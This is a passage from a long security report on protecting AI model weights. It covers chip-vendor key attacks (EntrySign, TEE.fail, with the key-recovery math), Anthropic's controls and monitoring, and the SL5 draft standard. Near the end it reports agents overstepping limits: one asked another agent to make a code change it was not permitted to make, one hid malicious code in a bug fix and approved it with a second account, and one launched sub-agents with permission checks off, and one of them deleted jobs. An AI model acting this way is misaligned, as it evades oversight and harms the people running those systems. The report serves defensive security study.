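The company can avoid this choice by withdrawing release 7 at once and returning to release 6, but only if release 6 has no other known flaws and the KMS can still accept it. If the company has to shorten the review, it can reduce the risk by limiting release 8 to the repair and leaving new features for release 9, because reviewers can check 20 changed lines in an afternoon much more carefully than 2,000.

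## Chip vendors' signing and attestation keys: EntrySign and TEE.fail

An AI company can review its own enclave code, rebuild it and restrict who edits the key policy, but it can do very little of this for the processor the code runs on. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA sign the firmware their chips run and certify the keys that sign attestation reports, so some of their employees have power over weights they have never handled. In 2025, researchers published two attacks that gave outsiders part of this power. EntrySign let a server's administrator load unauthorised microcode on AMD processors, and TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

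### What a vendor's insiders could do

Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid attestation report for any measurement without having the chip. Customers must therefore trust that nobody at the vendor kept a copy of the keys.

ANSSI counts the manufacturer as a possible attacker, along with anyone in its supply chain who could copy the keys, such as the factory that makes the chips. It also includes anyone who could coerce a supplier, which would cover some governments. Confidential computing isn't designed to stop any of these attackers.

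A vendor insider could also sign harmful firmware. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the attestation key depends on the firmware's version number, not its content. If someone at AMD signed harmful firmware under the current version number, the chip would derive the same key as for the genuine firmware, and the KMS could not tell the two apart. Shen and Qin discuss deriving the key from the firmware's measured content instead. With that change, AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number, and SEV-SNP would no longer support returning to older versions.

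Customers may not know everything a chip allows. Shen and Qin found an undocumented feature in AMD's Milan chips that lets someone permanently install another public key, which the chip then uses instead of AMD's to verify firmware. Using this feature was one of two ways they recovered the secret behind Milan's attestation keys.

Most thieves have easier options than recruiting someone at a chip company. A policy administrator like Dana, for example, can release the key in minutes. The threat from vendor insiders matters most to a developer that has already restricted its own staff and expects a state to attack it.

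### EntrySign: microcode that AMD never signed

Microcode controls how a processor carries out each machine instruction. AMD issues updates to it, and the processor checks AMD's signature before loading one. Google researchers Rizzo, Janke and colleagues presented EntrySign, a way past this check that let them change what ordinary instructions did.

A digital signature covers a short hash of a file, so it is only safe if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. AMD used a function called AES-CMAC for this step. As TechSpot explains, AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, not a secure hash function. It lets people who share a secret key check each other's messages. In simplified form, it divides the data into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and calculates

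Cᵢ = E(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

where E is encryption with the secret key and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The last C is the result. Without the key, nobody can predict it. But anyone who has the key can also run E backwards, and can therefore choose a block that produces whatever result they want.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's discovery that the key from an old Zen 1 processor was an example key printed in a US government standard. AMD had kept using that key in later generations, so the researchers could make microcode that passed AMD's signature check without stealing its private signing key.

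AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected by EntrySign, including its Naples, Rome, Milan and Genoa server chips. It later added Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. An attacker needed administrator rights on the host but no physical access.

AMD warned that malicious microcode could cause a SEV-SNP virtual machine to lose its confidentiality and integrity. The measurement offers little protection because it covers the software in the enclave, not how the processor executes it. The KMS could therefore release the key to the approved program while altered microcode exposed what that program did with it.

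AMD's fix is new microcode that blocks malicious updates. Some machines also need new SEV firmware for the attestation report to show that the fix is in place. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) notes that a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. The KMS should refuse any machine whose report doesn't show the fix.

### TEE.fail: reading a key from memory traffic

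The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a device called an interposer on the connection between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current type in servers, to record the encrypted data that passes through. The researchers built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also needed control of the host's operating system, which they modified to place the data they wanted on the one memory channel they could observe.

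Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes. WireTap, a related attack on older memory, obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

The attack works because Intel and AMD servers use deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this while a program was making a digital signature. In the common ECDSA method, the signer has a permanent private key *d* and picks a new secret number *u* for each signature. The signature consists of *r*, which the signer calculates from *u*, and

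s = u⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where *z* is a hash of the message and *n* is a fixed public number. To calculate *r*, the program looks up entries in a table, and *u* determines which entries it reads. The researchers matched the ciphertext of each lookup to the ciphertext of a table entry, which gave them *u*. Anyone who knows *u* can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(s·u − z) mod n

One signature was therefore enough to reveal the permanent key. The results differed between vendors.

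| Hardware | What the researchers obtained | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys | Forge a report for any enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Signing keys used by software inside a virtual machine | Sign as that software, but not forge AMD's attestation |
| NVIDIA GPUs | No key, only a genuine report from another computer | Pass the GPU check while running a workload without protection |

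The Intel key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which means Intel considered it fully patched. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the keys that sign reports. The researchers used it to certify a signing key of their own.

Unmitigated Risk lists AMD's attestation keys among those that TEE.fail extracted, but for AMD, Chuang and colleagues report extracting only keys from the OpenSSL encryption library inside a guest. Other attacks have made it possible to forge AMD's attestation reports. In 2021, researchers with physical access to Zen 1 through Zen 3 processors extracted the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys by disturbing the chips' voltage. Shen and Qin later did the same on Milan with software alone.

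The NVIDIA attack worked because nothing linked the CPU's attestation report to the GPU's. A verifier received a forged CPU report and a genuine GPU report, and could not detect that the GPU was in a different computer.

Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, the blockchain whose builds Wilde and colleagues tested, and used it to get the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation key would not have prevented this. Similar methods may expose model weights. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, extracted weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. AMD has since added a feature that hides this ciphertext from the host's software but not from an interposer.

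### How one stolen key releases the weights

Suppose a thief has extracted a certification key from one Intel server and has a copy of the encrypted weights. The key release then runs almost as it would for an honest enclave:

1. On an ordinary computer, the thief creates a key pair (*pk*, *sk*).
2. The thief writes a report containing *pk* and the measurement *m* of the company's approved enclave program.
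3. The thief signs the report with an attestation key that the stolen key has certified.
4. The KMS finds a valid chain of certificates leading back to Intel, and finds *m* on its list.
5. The KMS encrypts the weights' key *K* to *pk*, and the thief uses *sk* to recover it.

No enclave ever existed, and the thief didn't change any code, build, signature or policy, so the company's reviewers and rebuild teams had nothing to catch. The approved program's entry in the transparency log is genuine. The KMS log shows a key release to an approved measurement, which looks normal unless someone notices that the machine is unfamiliar.

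If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel chip, a thief can buy a compatible server and extract its attestation key at home. The thief must still get the encrypted weights and reach the KMS, and an insider is more likely than a stranger to do both.

### Why vendors call physical attacks out of scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks.

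The vendors accepted weaker encryption so they could protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the switch to deterministic encryption was meant to raise this limit to one terabyte, which large models need. The switch can't easily be reversed on existing chips, since Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption hardware. Vendors do sometimes address attacks they consider outside their threat models, as AMD did when it fixed a physical attack on its SEV firmware as an extra precaution.

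According to Schneier on Security, physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to protect against. This is a fair criticism of how companies market enclaves, though AMD and Intel do state in their technical documents that physical attacks are excluded. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out a more practical problem, which is that an attestation report doesn't reveal who operates the machine, so a user can't judge the risk of a physical attack.

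Thiergart and colleagues treat the exclusion as a gap that vendors must close before their hardware can meet the highest security level. They want tamper protection for every part of an AI accelerator that holds unencrypted data, including computing cores and memory, and suggest having the chip erase its secrets when it detects tampering. Developers would have to ask for these features years in advance, before the vendor finishes the chip's design.

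Until then, data centre staff remain insiders. A technician who replaces faulty memory modules has a normal reason to open a server. The technician would also need control of the host's operating system, so the attack takes either one person with both kinds of access or two people working together. A company can make this harder by splitting the two kinds of access between different teams, and by having the KMS withhold keys from an opened server until someone else inspects it.

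The danger is greater when a developer runs its model on a customer's premises, where the customer may control the building, the staff and the machine.

### Releasing keys only to known chips

The most useful remedy is for the developer to list each chip before putting it into service and for the KMS to reject reports from unlisted chips. Chuang and colleagues recommend limiting secrets to processors in places known to be secure, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. A list stops a thief who buys a server and extracts its key at home, but not someone who extracts a key from a listed server.

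Recording each chip's public attestation key is safer for the developer than recording only its identification number. A vendor insider could certify a new key under a listed number, but would need the matching private key to get past a list of public keys. Listing public keys wouldn't help if the vendor had kept a copy of the chip's secrets. On AMD chips, the developer would also have to record a new key after each firmware update that raises the version number.

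Inventories are hardest to trust in a public cloud. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, points out that customers depend on the cloud provider for a machine's identifier and have no other authoritative source for its location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to verify that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre. Such evidence could rule out a server in a thief's home, but not an attack by a dishonest data centre employee.

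Whoever can add a chip to the inventory becomes another kind of policy administrator, so additions need the same approvals and waiting periods as changes to the key policy. This is probably manageable in a stable fleet. A company that replaces 3% of its 10,000 servers each year adds about six chips a week. But if it rented different cloud machines every hour, it couldn't approve each one by hand.

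### Requiring more than one vendor

Using several vendors can increase or reduce the risk, depending on whether a thief has to defeat one of them or all of them. elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre. If three vendors each had an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If a thief had to compromise two particular vendors at once, the chance would be 0.01², or 0.01%.

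Asking for two reports does not achieve this by itself. In the NVIDIA case, the verifier had reports from two vendors and still accepted an unprotected machine. Once the KMS sends *K* to a fake CPU enclave, the thief has *K* and no longer needs the GPU.

A stronger design would split *K* in two. The KMS would release one part to the CPU enclave and encrypt the other so that only the accelerator could read it. The accelerator would combine the parts and decrypt the weights internally. A thief who forged a CPU report would then get only one part of *K*. This requires accelerators that can receive keys and isolate memory without relying on the CPU, which NVIDIA's Blackwell chips cannot fully do.

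The two vendors may not be independent either. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in California, so the same government might be able to compel all three. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for an international AI treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. An American developer that mainly fears foreign spies may care less.

### Open designs and firmware audits

Open designs let outsiders check the part of a chip that verifies firmware and holds its identity. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs are already used in products such as Chromebooks. An open design would probably have exposed AMD's use of a published example key much sooner. But customers can't easily confirm that a factory followed the design, and someone still has to create and certify the chip's keys. A physically unclonable function could address this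 by deriving a chip's identity from tiny variations in its manufacture, so that no vendor has to install a key.

Audits of closed firmware are easier to arrange, and they find flaws. According to Shen and Qin, a joint review by Google and AMD found several vulnerabilities in the firmware of AMD's security processor before SEV-SNP's release. AMD published part of this firmware in 2023, and an outside researcher then found typing errors and missing input checks. AMD credits internal and third-party audits with finding the EPYC flaws it disclosed in February 2026.

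These audits cannot rule out a deliberate backdoor. The EntrySign weakness persisted through several generations of processors, and an auditor who approves one version has no control over what the vendor signs next. A vendor could reduce this second risk by publishing a hash of every signed release in a transparency log, as Apple does for its servers. The KMS would also need an attestation report that identified the exact firmware, not just its version number.

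Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers test a sample of accelerators themselves before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They also recommend X-ray inspection and electrical tests for critical components. These tests are better at finding counterfeit or faulty parts than at finding a backdoor that waits for a secret signal.

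### Guarding the machines

Of the remedies here, only guards, locked cages and cameras directly address TEE.fail on a listed server. ANSSI tells users who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own physically protected hardware. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, acknowledges that large cloud companies already have strong physical protections, but says it is unclear whether a government could compel them to attack their own enclaves.

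Guarding works best together with an inventory, because a thief then has to reach a listed server and can't avoid the guards by extracting a key from a machine somewhere else. The company also knows which buildings to protect. For servers on a customer's premises, the developer can keep a separate inventory and give those chips only the keys for models whose theft it could tolerate.

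## What Anthropic has disclosed about its own controls

Anthropic co-wrote the white paper on confidential inference and has described the controls it applies to its own staff and systems. These disclosures show how close one leading developer has come to the designs in the white paper and in RAND's report. Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

### The controls of May 2025

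In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls that the company added.

An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. In July 2023, Anthropic announced in *Frontier model security* that it was implementing two-party controls. A thief who takes over one account can't get the weights this way without also deceiving the approver. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker got past a similar rule by controlling two accounts.

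Anthropic also tightened how it approves software. In the code repositories that matter most to weight security, some changes need extra reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the critical parts. The build system checks signatures under the SLSA framework, which RAND recommends. Only approved programs can run on employees' devices. This helps keep malware off a laptop, but it doesn't restrict what an approved program does on an inference server.

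The most experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would give defenders time to notice a theft. The limit would do little against an enclave program that leaks only the short key to an encrypted copy. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks.

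### Which insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required ASL-3 to protect the weights against "most attackers". The version in force in May 2025 divided insiders by their access:

- A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

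ASL-3 covered basic insiders. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, meaning those whom a government has recruited or coerced.

Whether someone counts as a sophisticated insider depends on access rather than skill. A new engineer who can request an hour's access qualifies, but even a highly skilled hacker in the sales department does not. Anthropic applies controls to the engineer, including a two-party rule designed for such requests, but does not promise that they would stop a determined attempt at theft.

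Many of the people who still have power over the weights after hardware isolation probably fall outside the promise. A policy administrator like Dana, who can grant herself access, seems to be a sophisticated insider. An enclave code author is harder to classify, because the definition seems to have been written with logins in mind. An author who never logs in to an inference server might count as a basic insider, even though their code handles the decrypted weights.

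Anthropic left out the most capable state attackers because ASL-3 was meant mainly to keep people with basic technical training from using Claude to make weapons, and because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to what a state could already do. This reasoning applies less well to insiders, because an employee who sells or publishes the weights could make them available to the people ASL-3 is meant to stop.

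Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but kept the exclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says version 3 dropped the fixed lists of required controls because they were too rigid. The policy still excluded sophisticated insiders because stopping them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made. Anthropic says the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. A second risk report followed in August, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's detailed summary of it, says the exclusion was still in place. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

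### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In an online dispute in late 2025, a critic argued that this breached Anthropic's own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic thought it about as likely as not that at least one of the three companies had a team that could, with an executive's backing, get unlimited physical access to a server running Claude and extract the weights. The critic saw only about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, but objected that the policy made no exception for such an attempt.

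An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders covered this case, because people at a partner company can be insiders too. The critic answered that almost nobody would read "insiders" that way, and estimated that this reading would expand the exclusion from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. The employee said that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. He doubted that thousands of people at the partners had such access, and offered to press for clearer wording. A colleague added that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud.

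The two sides also disagreed about whether the theft was feasible. One participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its employees cannot log in to a customer's machine, and that NCC Group had found no gaps in this design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it.

The critic has the better case on the wording. The policy tied its definitions of insiders to the phrase "internal employees" and listed corporate espionage teams separately. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to have their own insider threat protections, which suggests that it regards their staff as the partners' insiders. As for feasibility, Nitro's design protects well against a curious administrator but less well against a company that has decided to attack its own customer, because Amazon both builds the isolation and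 vouches for it. The February risk report kept the old definition, based on access to systems that process weights, so the disputed wording remains.

### Ten controls and the employee they have to stop

The February report lists ten notable controls on model weights. Several are designed to make stolen credentials useless, but they do much less against an employee who uses their own. The table covers someone with a legitimate account and a company laptop who acts alone.

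| Control | Likely effect on that employee |
|---|---|
| Second approval for access to weights | The employee must recruit or deceive a colleague |
| Limits on outbound data | Copying the full weights takes longer and is easier to notice |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | The employee can't save the weights to storage outside Anthropic's control |
| Central monitoring | Unusual activity may alert the security team |
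| Separated networks | The employee can't easily reach systems outside their own job |
| Approved software only | The employee can't run unapproved tools on the laptop |
| Hardware security keys, approved devices, approved networks, hourly logins for privileged accounts | Little, because the employee can meet all four requirements |

The second approval matters most here. Anthropic applies it to requests for the weights and for "other sensitive resources", so it would stop an administrator from doing what Dana did only if those resources include the right to edit a key release policy.

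Outsiders can't easily judge how well the ten controls work. According to ai.rud.is, the August report also lists ten, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. The redactions are a sensible precaution, though they mean the public list shows what kinds of control exist but not how complete they are.

Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of copying its models' abilities, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers.

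### Claude as author and reviewer

None of the ten controls directly addresses a harmful change to the program that runs the model. Anthropic relies on code review to catch such changes, and the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes alongside weight security among its blocking measures. But Claude now writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. Engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, far more than people could review line by line.

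Claude therefore does much of the reviewing too. In May 2025 Anthropic used it mainly to help with routine changes and less sensitive files. Now several Claude agents, each with a narrow task, examine every proposed change. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere Claude can approve a change, and people later check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards riskier code. Clinton doesn't list the codebases that always need human approval, but code that decrypts weights or controls who gets the key is an obvious candidate.

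Clinton argues that separate reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, so one can catch what another misses. Giving each agent its own task and context should help, but agents built on the same model, or on closely related ones, may still overlook the same things. Anthropic tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them, though Clinton gives no detection rate. New reviewers only post comments for human approval until Anthropic trusts them. Clinton estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, but those bugs were presumably honest mistakes rather than deliberate leaks.

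People don't always watch Claude closely either. In February Anthropic reported that most users of its coding tool let it change code without asking them each time. When the tool did ask permission to run a command, the check was weak because almost every request was harmless and people had become less careful. Another Claude model also monitored a sample of these actions. In a pilot test, it caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. In normal use it raised about 10,000 alerts a week, which other models narrowed to around 20 transcripts for a researcher to read. Neither the monitor nor the staff found any action that would have contributed significantly to sabotage.

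Anthropic treats its agents as a new kind of insider threat, and Clinton gives an example. One agent investigates faults but has no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to change the code. A human reviewer stopped this, as the process intended. Clinton concluded that a company has to limit what an agent can access and do instead of relying on its instructions, and count the other agents it can contact as part of its access. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can contact someone who can edit a key policy.

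A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute, which, according to ai.rud.is, ran one challenge 122 times on several models with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets online. In the worst, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Jia Tan and the LiteLLM attacker had used false or stolen identities similarly. Because an AI agent can create or borrow a second identity, there is reason to require that at least one approver of enclave code be a verified human.

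AI authorship also gives more influence to employees who can edit Claude's instructions. Anthropic keeps its secure coding guidelines in files that Claude reads as it writes code. Someone who weakened those guidelines could affect many programs without writing any of them, so the files that govern enclave code need the same protection as the code.

These models are also Anthropic's most capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work.

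### The roadmap of October 2026

Anthropic publishes its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. By then, the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, but without the matching physical security, mostly to learn how much the controls would slow people down. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

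Anthropic was less hopeful in May, when early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It had also postponed the first phase of the project from May to September so that staff could work on more basic improvements. The two statements are compatible because isolating the servers that answer prompts is easier than isolating the researchers who train and study models.

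Another prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic wants this mainly to detect whether an attacker has secretly altered a model. A strict enough version might also make it harder for a malicious serving program to hide stolen data in the wording of the answers.

Anthropic has set two targets that bear directly on insiders. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to its internal systems. In October it added the physical security of data centres to the second target because it is building more of its own.

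An incident from the August report shows why the records matter. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though monitoring still didn't cover everyone who used sensitive clusters.

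Central records would help in such a case, but whoever runs the system that searches them could hide their own activity or an accomplice's.

Anthropic thinks its AI systems might be able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before its July target.

### Enclaves in use and enclaves under study

Anthropic's public lists of weight security controls don't include enclaves that decrypt the weights only for attested code. The closest item in its plans is isolated inference, but an isolated network is not an enclave, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it will combine the two. *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout the research and development of its models. It also considered continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system that would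 let researchers use models without touching the raw weights. By April it had chosen the high-security prototype and the check on answers instead. Its purchase of Opaque in October suggests that it is still interested in enclaves, but doesn't show that Claude's weights already depend on them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written about enclaves as a goal. In May 2024 OpenAI called for confidential computing on AI accelerators, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an attested chip. A month later it described controls on its research systems that resembled Anthropic's. Several people had to approve access to stored weights, and outbound traffic could go only to approved destinations. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from May 2024, made confidential computing its highest security level. These documents are more than two years old, so they are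 weak evidence of what either company does now.

The best-documented use of an enclave for a leading developer's weights is still Trask and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a single evaluation of a small model.

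## The SL5 draft standard: vetting, dual authorization and bandwidth limits

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, the attackers that Anthropic leaves out of its promises. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, appeared in March 2026. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with a technical group of about 100 people from AI labs, data centre companies and government. The acknowledgements name Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, though neither necessarily endorses the contents.

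Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of published research. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion, and can use access their government has built up over decades. The draft is mainly for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. It counts a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider but has no controls specifically for one yet.

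Today's labs are well short of SL5. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, predicts that labs on their current path will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

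The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues' June update has 43 controls and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force is building mock SL5 data centres with AI labs, according to MATS, a research training programme.

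Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines rather than hardware-shielded processes or virtual machines. The AI chips inside them must still shield their memory from the host.

### Five sensitivity levels

The lab gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Each level adds to the duties of the one below.

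| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and 2 | Background disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | More intensive still | Accepting dual authorization; giving notice of travel |
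| SenL-5 | The same interviews | Intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The form is modelled on the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. That difference is small, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from monitoring and limits on what one person can do.

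Restrictions on former staff are less effective for enclave code authors, because an author who plants a leak before resigning can use it later without logging in. When an author leaves, the lab should therefore close the account and review the author's recent changes again.

The network's equipment and workstations are all in "Red Zones", rooms built to the standards for handling US intelligence secrets. SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. This would make an attack like TEE.fail much harder, because a technician could not open a server alone.

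The rule would be expensive to staff. Keeping two people in a room day and night takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays. Ordinary researchers would also have to work in Red Zones, so a lab would need either many escorts or many more SenL-5 staff than the small group who look after the weights. Clearing hundreds of researchers at SenL-5 would defeat much of the purpose of having a top level.

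### What developers, signers and administrators must do

Levels depend on access to security-critical infrastructure as well as to the weights. A lab could therefore put enclave code authors, build operators, signers and policy administrators at SenL-4 or SenL-5 even if they never log in to a machine that holds the weights.

The draft allows developers to run only tested and signed code in a Weight Enclave and bans interactive coding there. This stops an administrator from logging in and changing a program after attestation, a risk that Trask and colleagues warned about. The rules are looser outside the Weight Enclaves, where AI-written experiments can run without full human review, but only on confined machines with few privileges.

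The draft extends screening to outside developers of critical components. This might work for a contractor, but not for an unpaid maintainer like Jia Tan, whom nobody had met and who could ignore a screening request. If a supplier poses an unacceptable risk, Thiergart and colleagues suggest custom development, with the lab keeping the source code, build scripts and tests. A lab could do this for a compression library, but hardly for the Linux kernel.

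The SL5 draft standard requires AI chips to check a signature on every program they run, including the small ones that carry out individual operations. The draft doesn't specify how many people must approve a signature. Its dual authorization rule requires two people for sensitive commands, but each lab decides which commands are sensitive. The rule emphasizes operations involving the weights or the keys that protect them, so a lab could follow it and still let one person sign enclave code.

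The lab's list of sensitive commands should therefore also cover signing and changes to the build system, key policies and the list itself.

### Dividing the path from source code to key

At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two custodians on the same team would satisfy this rule, even if one manager hired both and decides their pay. That manager could pressure them into approving a theft, or pick two people who would agree to it.

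A stronger arrangement divides the work among three groups that report to different executives. Engineering writes and runs the software, Security checks it, and Custody looks after keys and has no other role in releases.

| Step | Who does it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Write a change | An engineer | Nobody until review |
| Review the change | A second engineer | A Security reviewer |
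| Build the program | Engineering | Security, whose separate build must match |
| Sign the program | Custody | Security, after checking the reviews and both builds |
| Edit the key release policy | Custody | Engineering and Security |

No group can leak the weights on its own. Engineering can write code that leaks them and approve it internally, but it can't pass the Security review or sign the program. Security can't write changes, and if it tampers with its own build, the result won't match Engineering's. Custody can neither sign a program nor edit the policy alone. Policy edits need all three groups because an edit can release the key without any of the earlier steps.

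The division is weakest against a well-hidden leak, because someone who gets one past both reviewers needs no accomplice. Dual authorization also adds little if the second person approves requests out of habit.

Separate job titles also give little protection if everyone's login is controlled by one administrator, who could reset a Security reviewer's password, issue a new security key and approve a change as that reviewer. Each group should therefore issue its own members' credentials in person. The draft suggests enforcing dual authorization with split cryptographic secrets, as a quorum key service does, which leaves no setting for an administrator to switch off.

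NIST recommends rotating the people who give dual authorization, to make collusion harder. If a lab has ten custodians, two of them dishonest, and a computer randomly chooses two for each operation, there are 45 possible pairs, so the dishonest pair would come up about once in 45 operations. Rotating people between groups is riskier, because an engineer who wrote code that leaks weights in March and moved to Security in June might be asked to approve a release containing it. Nobody should approve a program that includes their own recent work.

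A chief executive who can replace all three executives could still appoint people willing to cooperate, although this would take time and colleagues would notice. A lab worried about this could have Custody report to the board or give Custody's role to an outside organisation.

### A bandwidth limit that holds even if the code is malicious

Vetting and approvals are meant to keep harmful code away from the weights, and a bandwidth limit still works if they fail. A device on the line out of each Weight Enclave restricts how fast any data can leave. Software inside the enclave cannot control the device, so even an approved program that is entirely malicious cannot exceed the limit.

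If a model has *S* bytes and the line carries *B* bits per second, the time needed to copy it is

t = 8S / B

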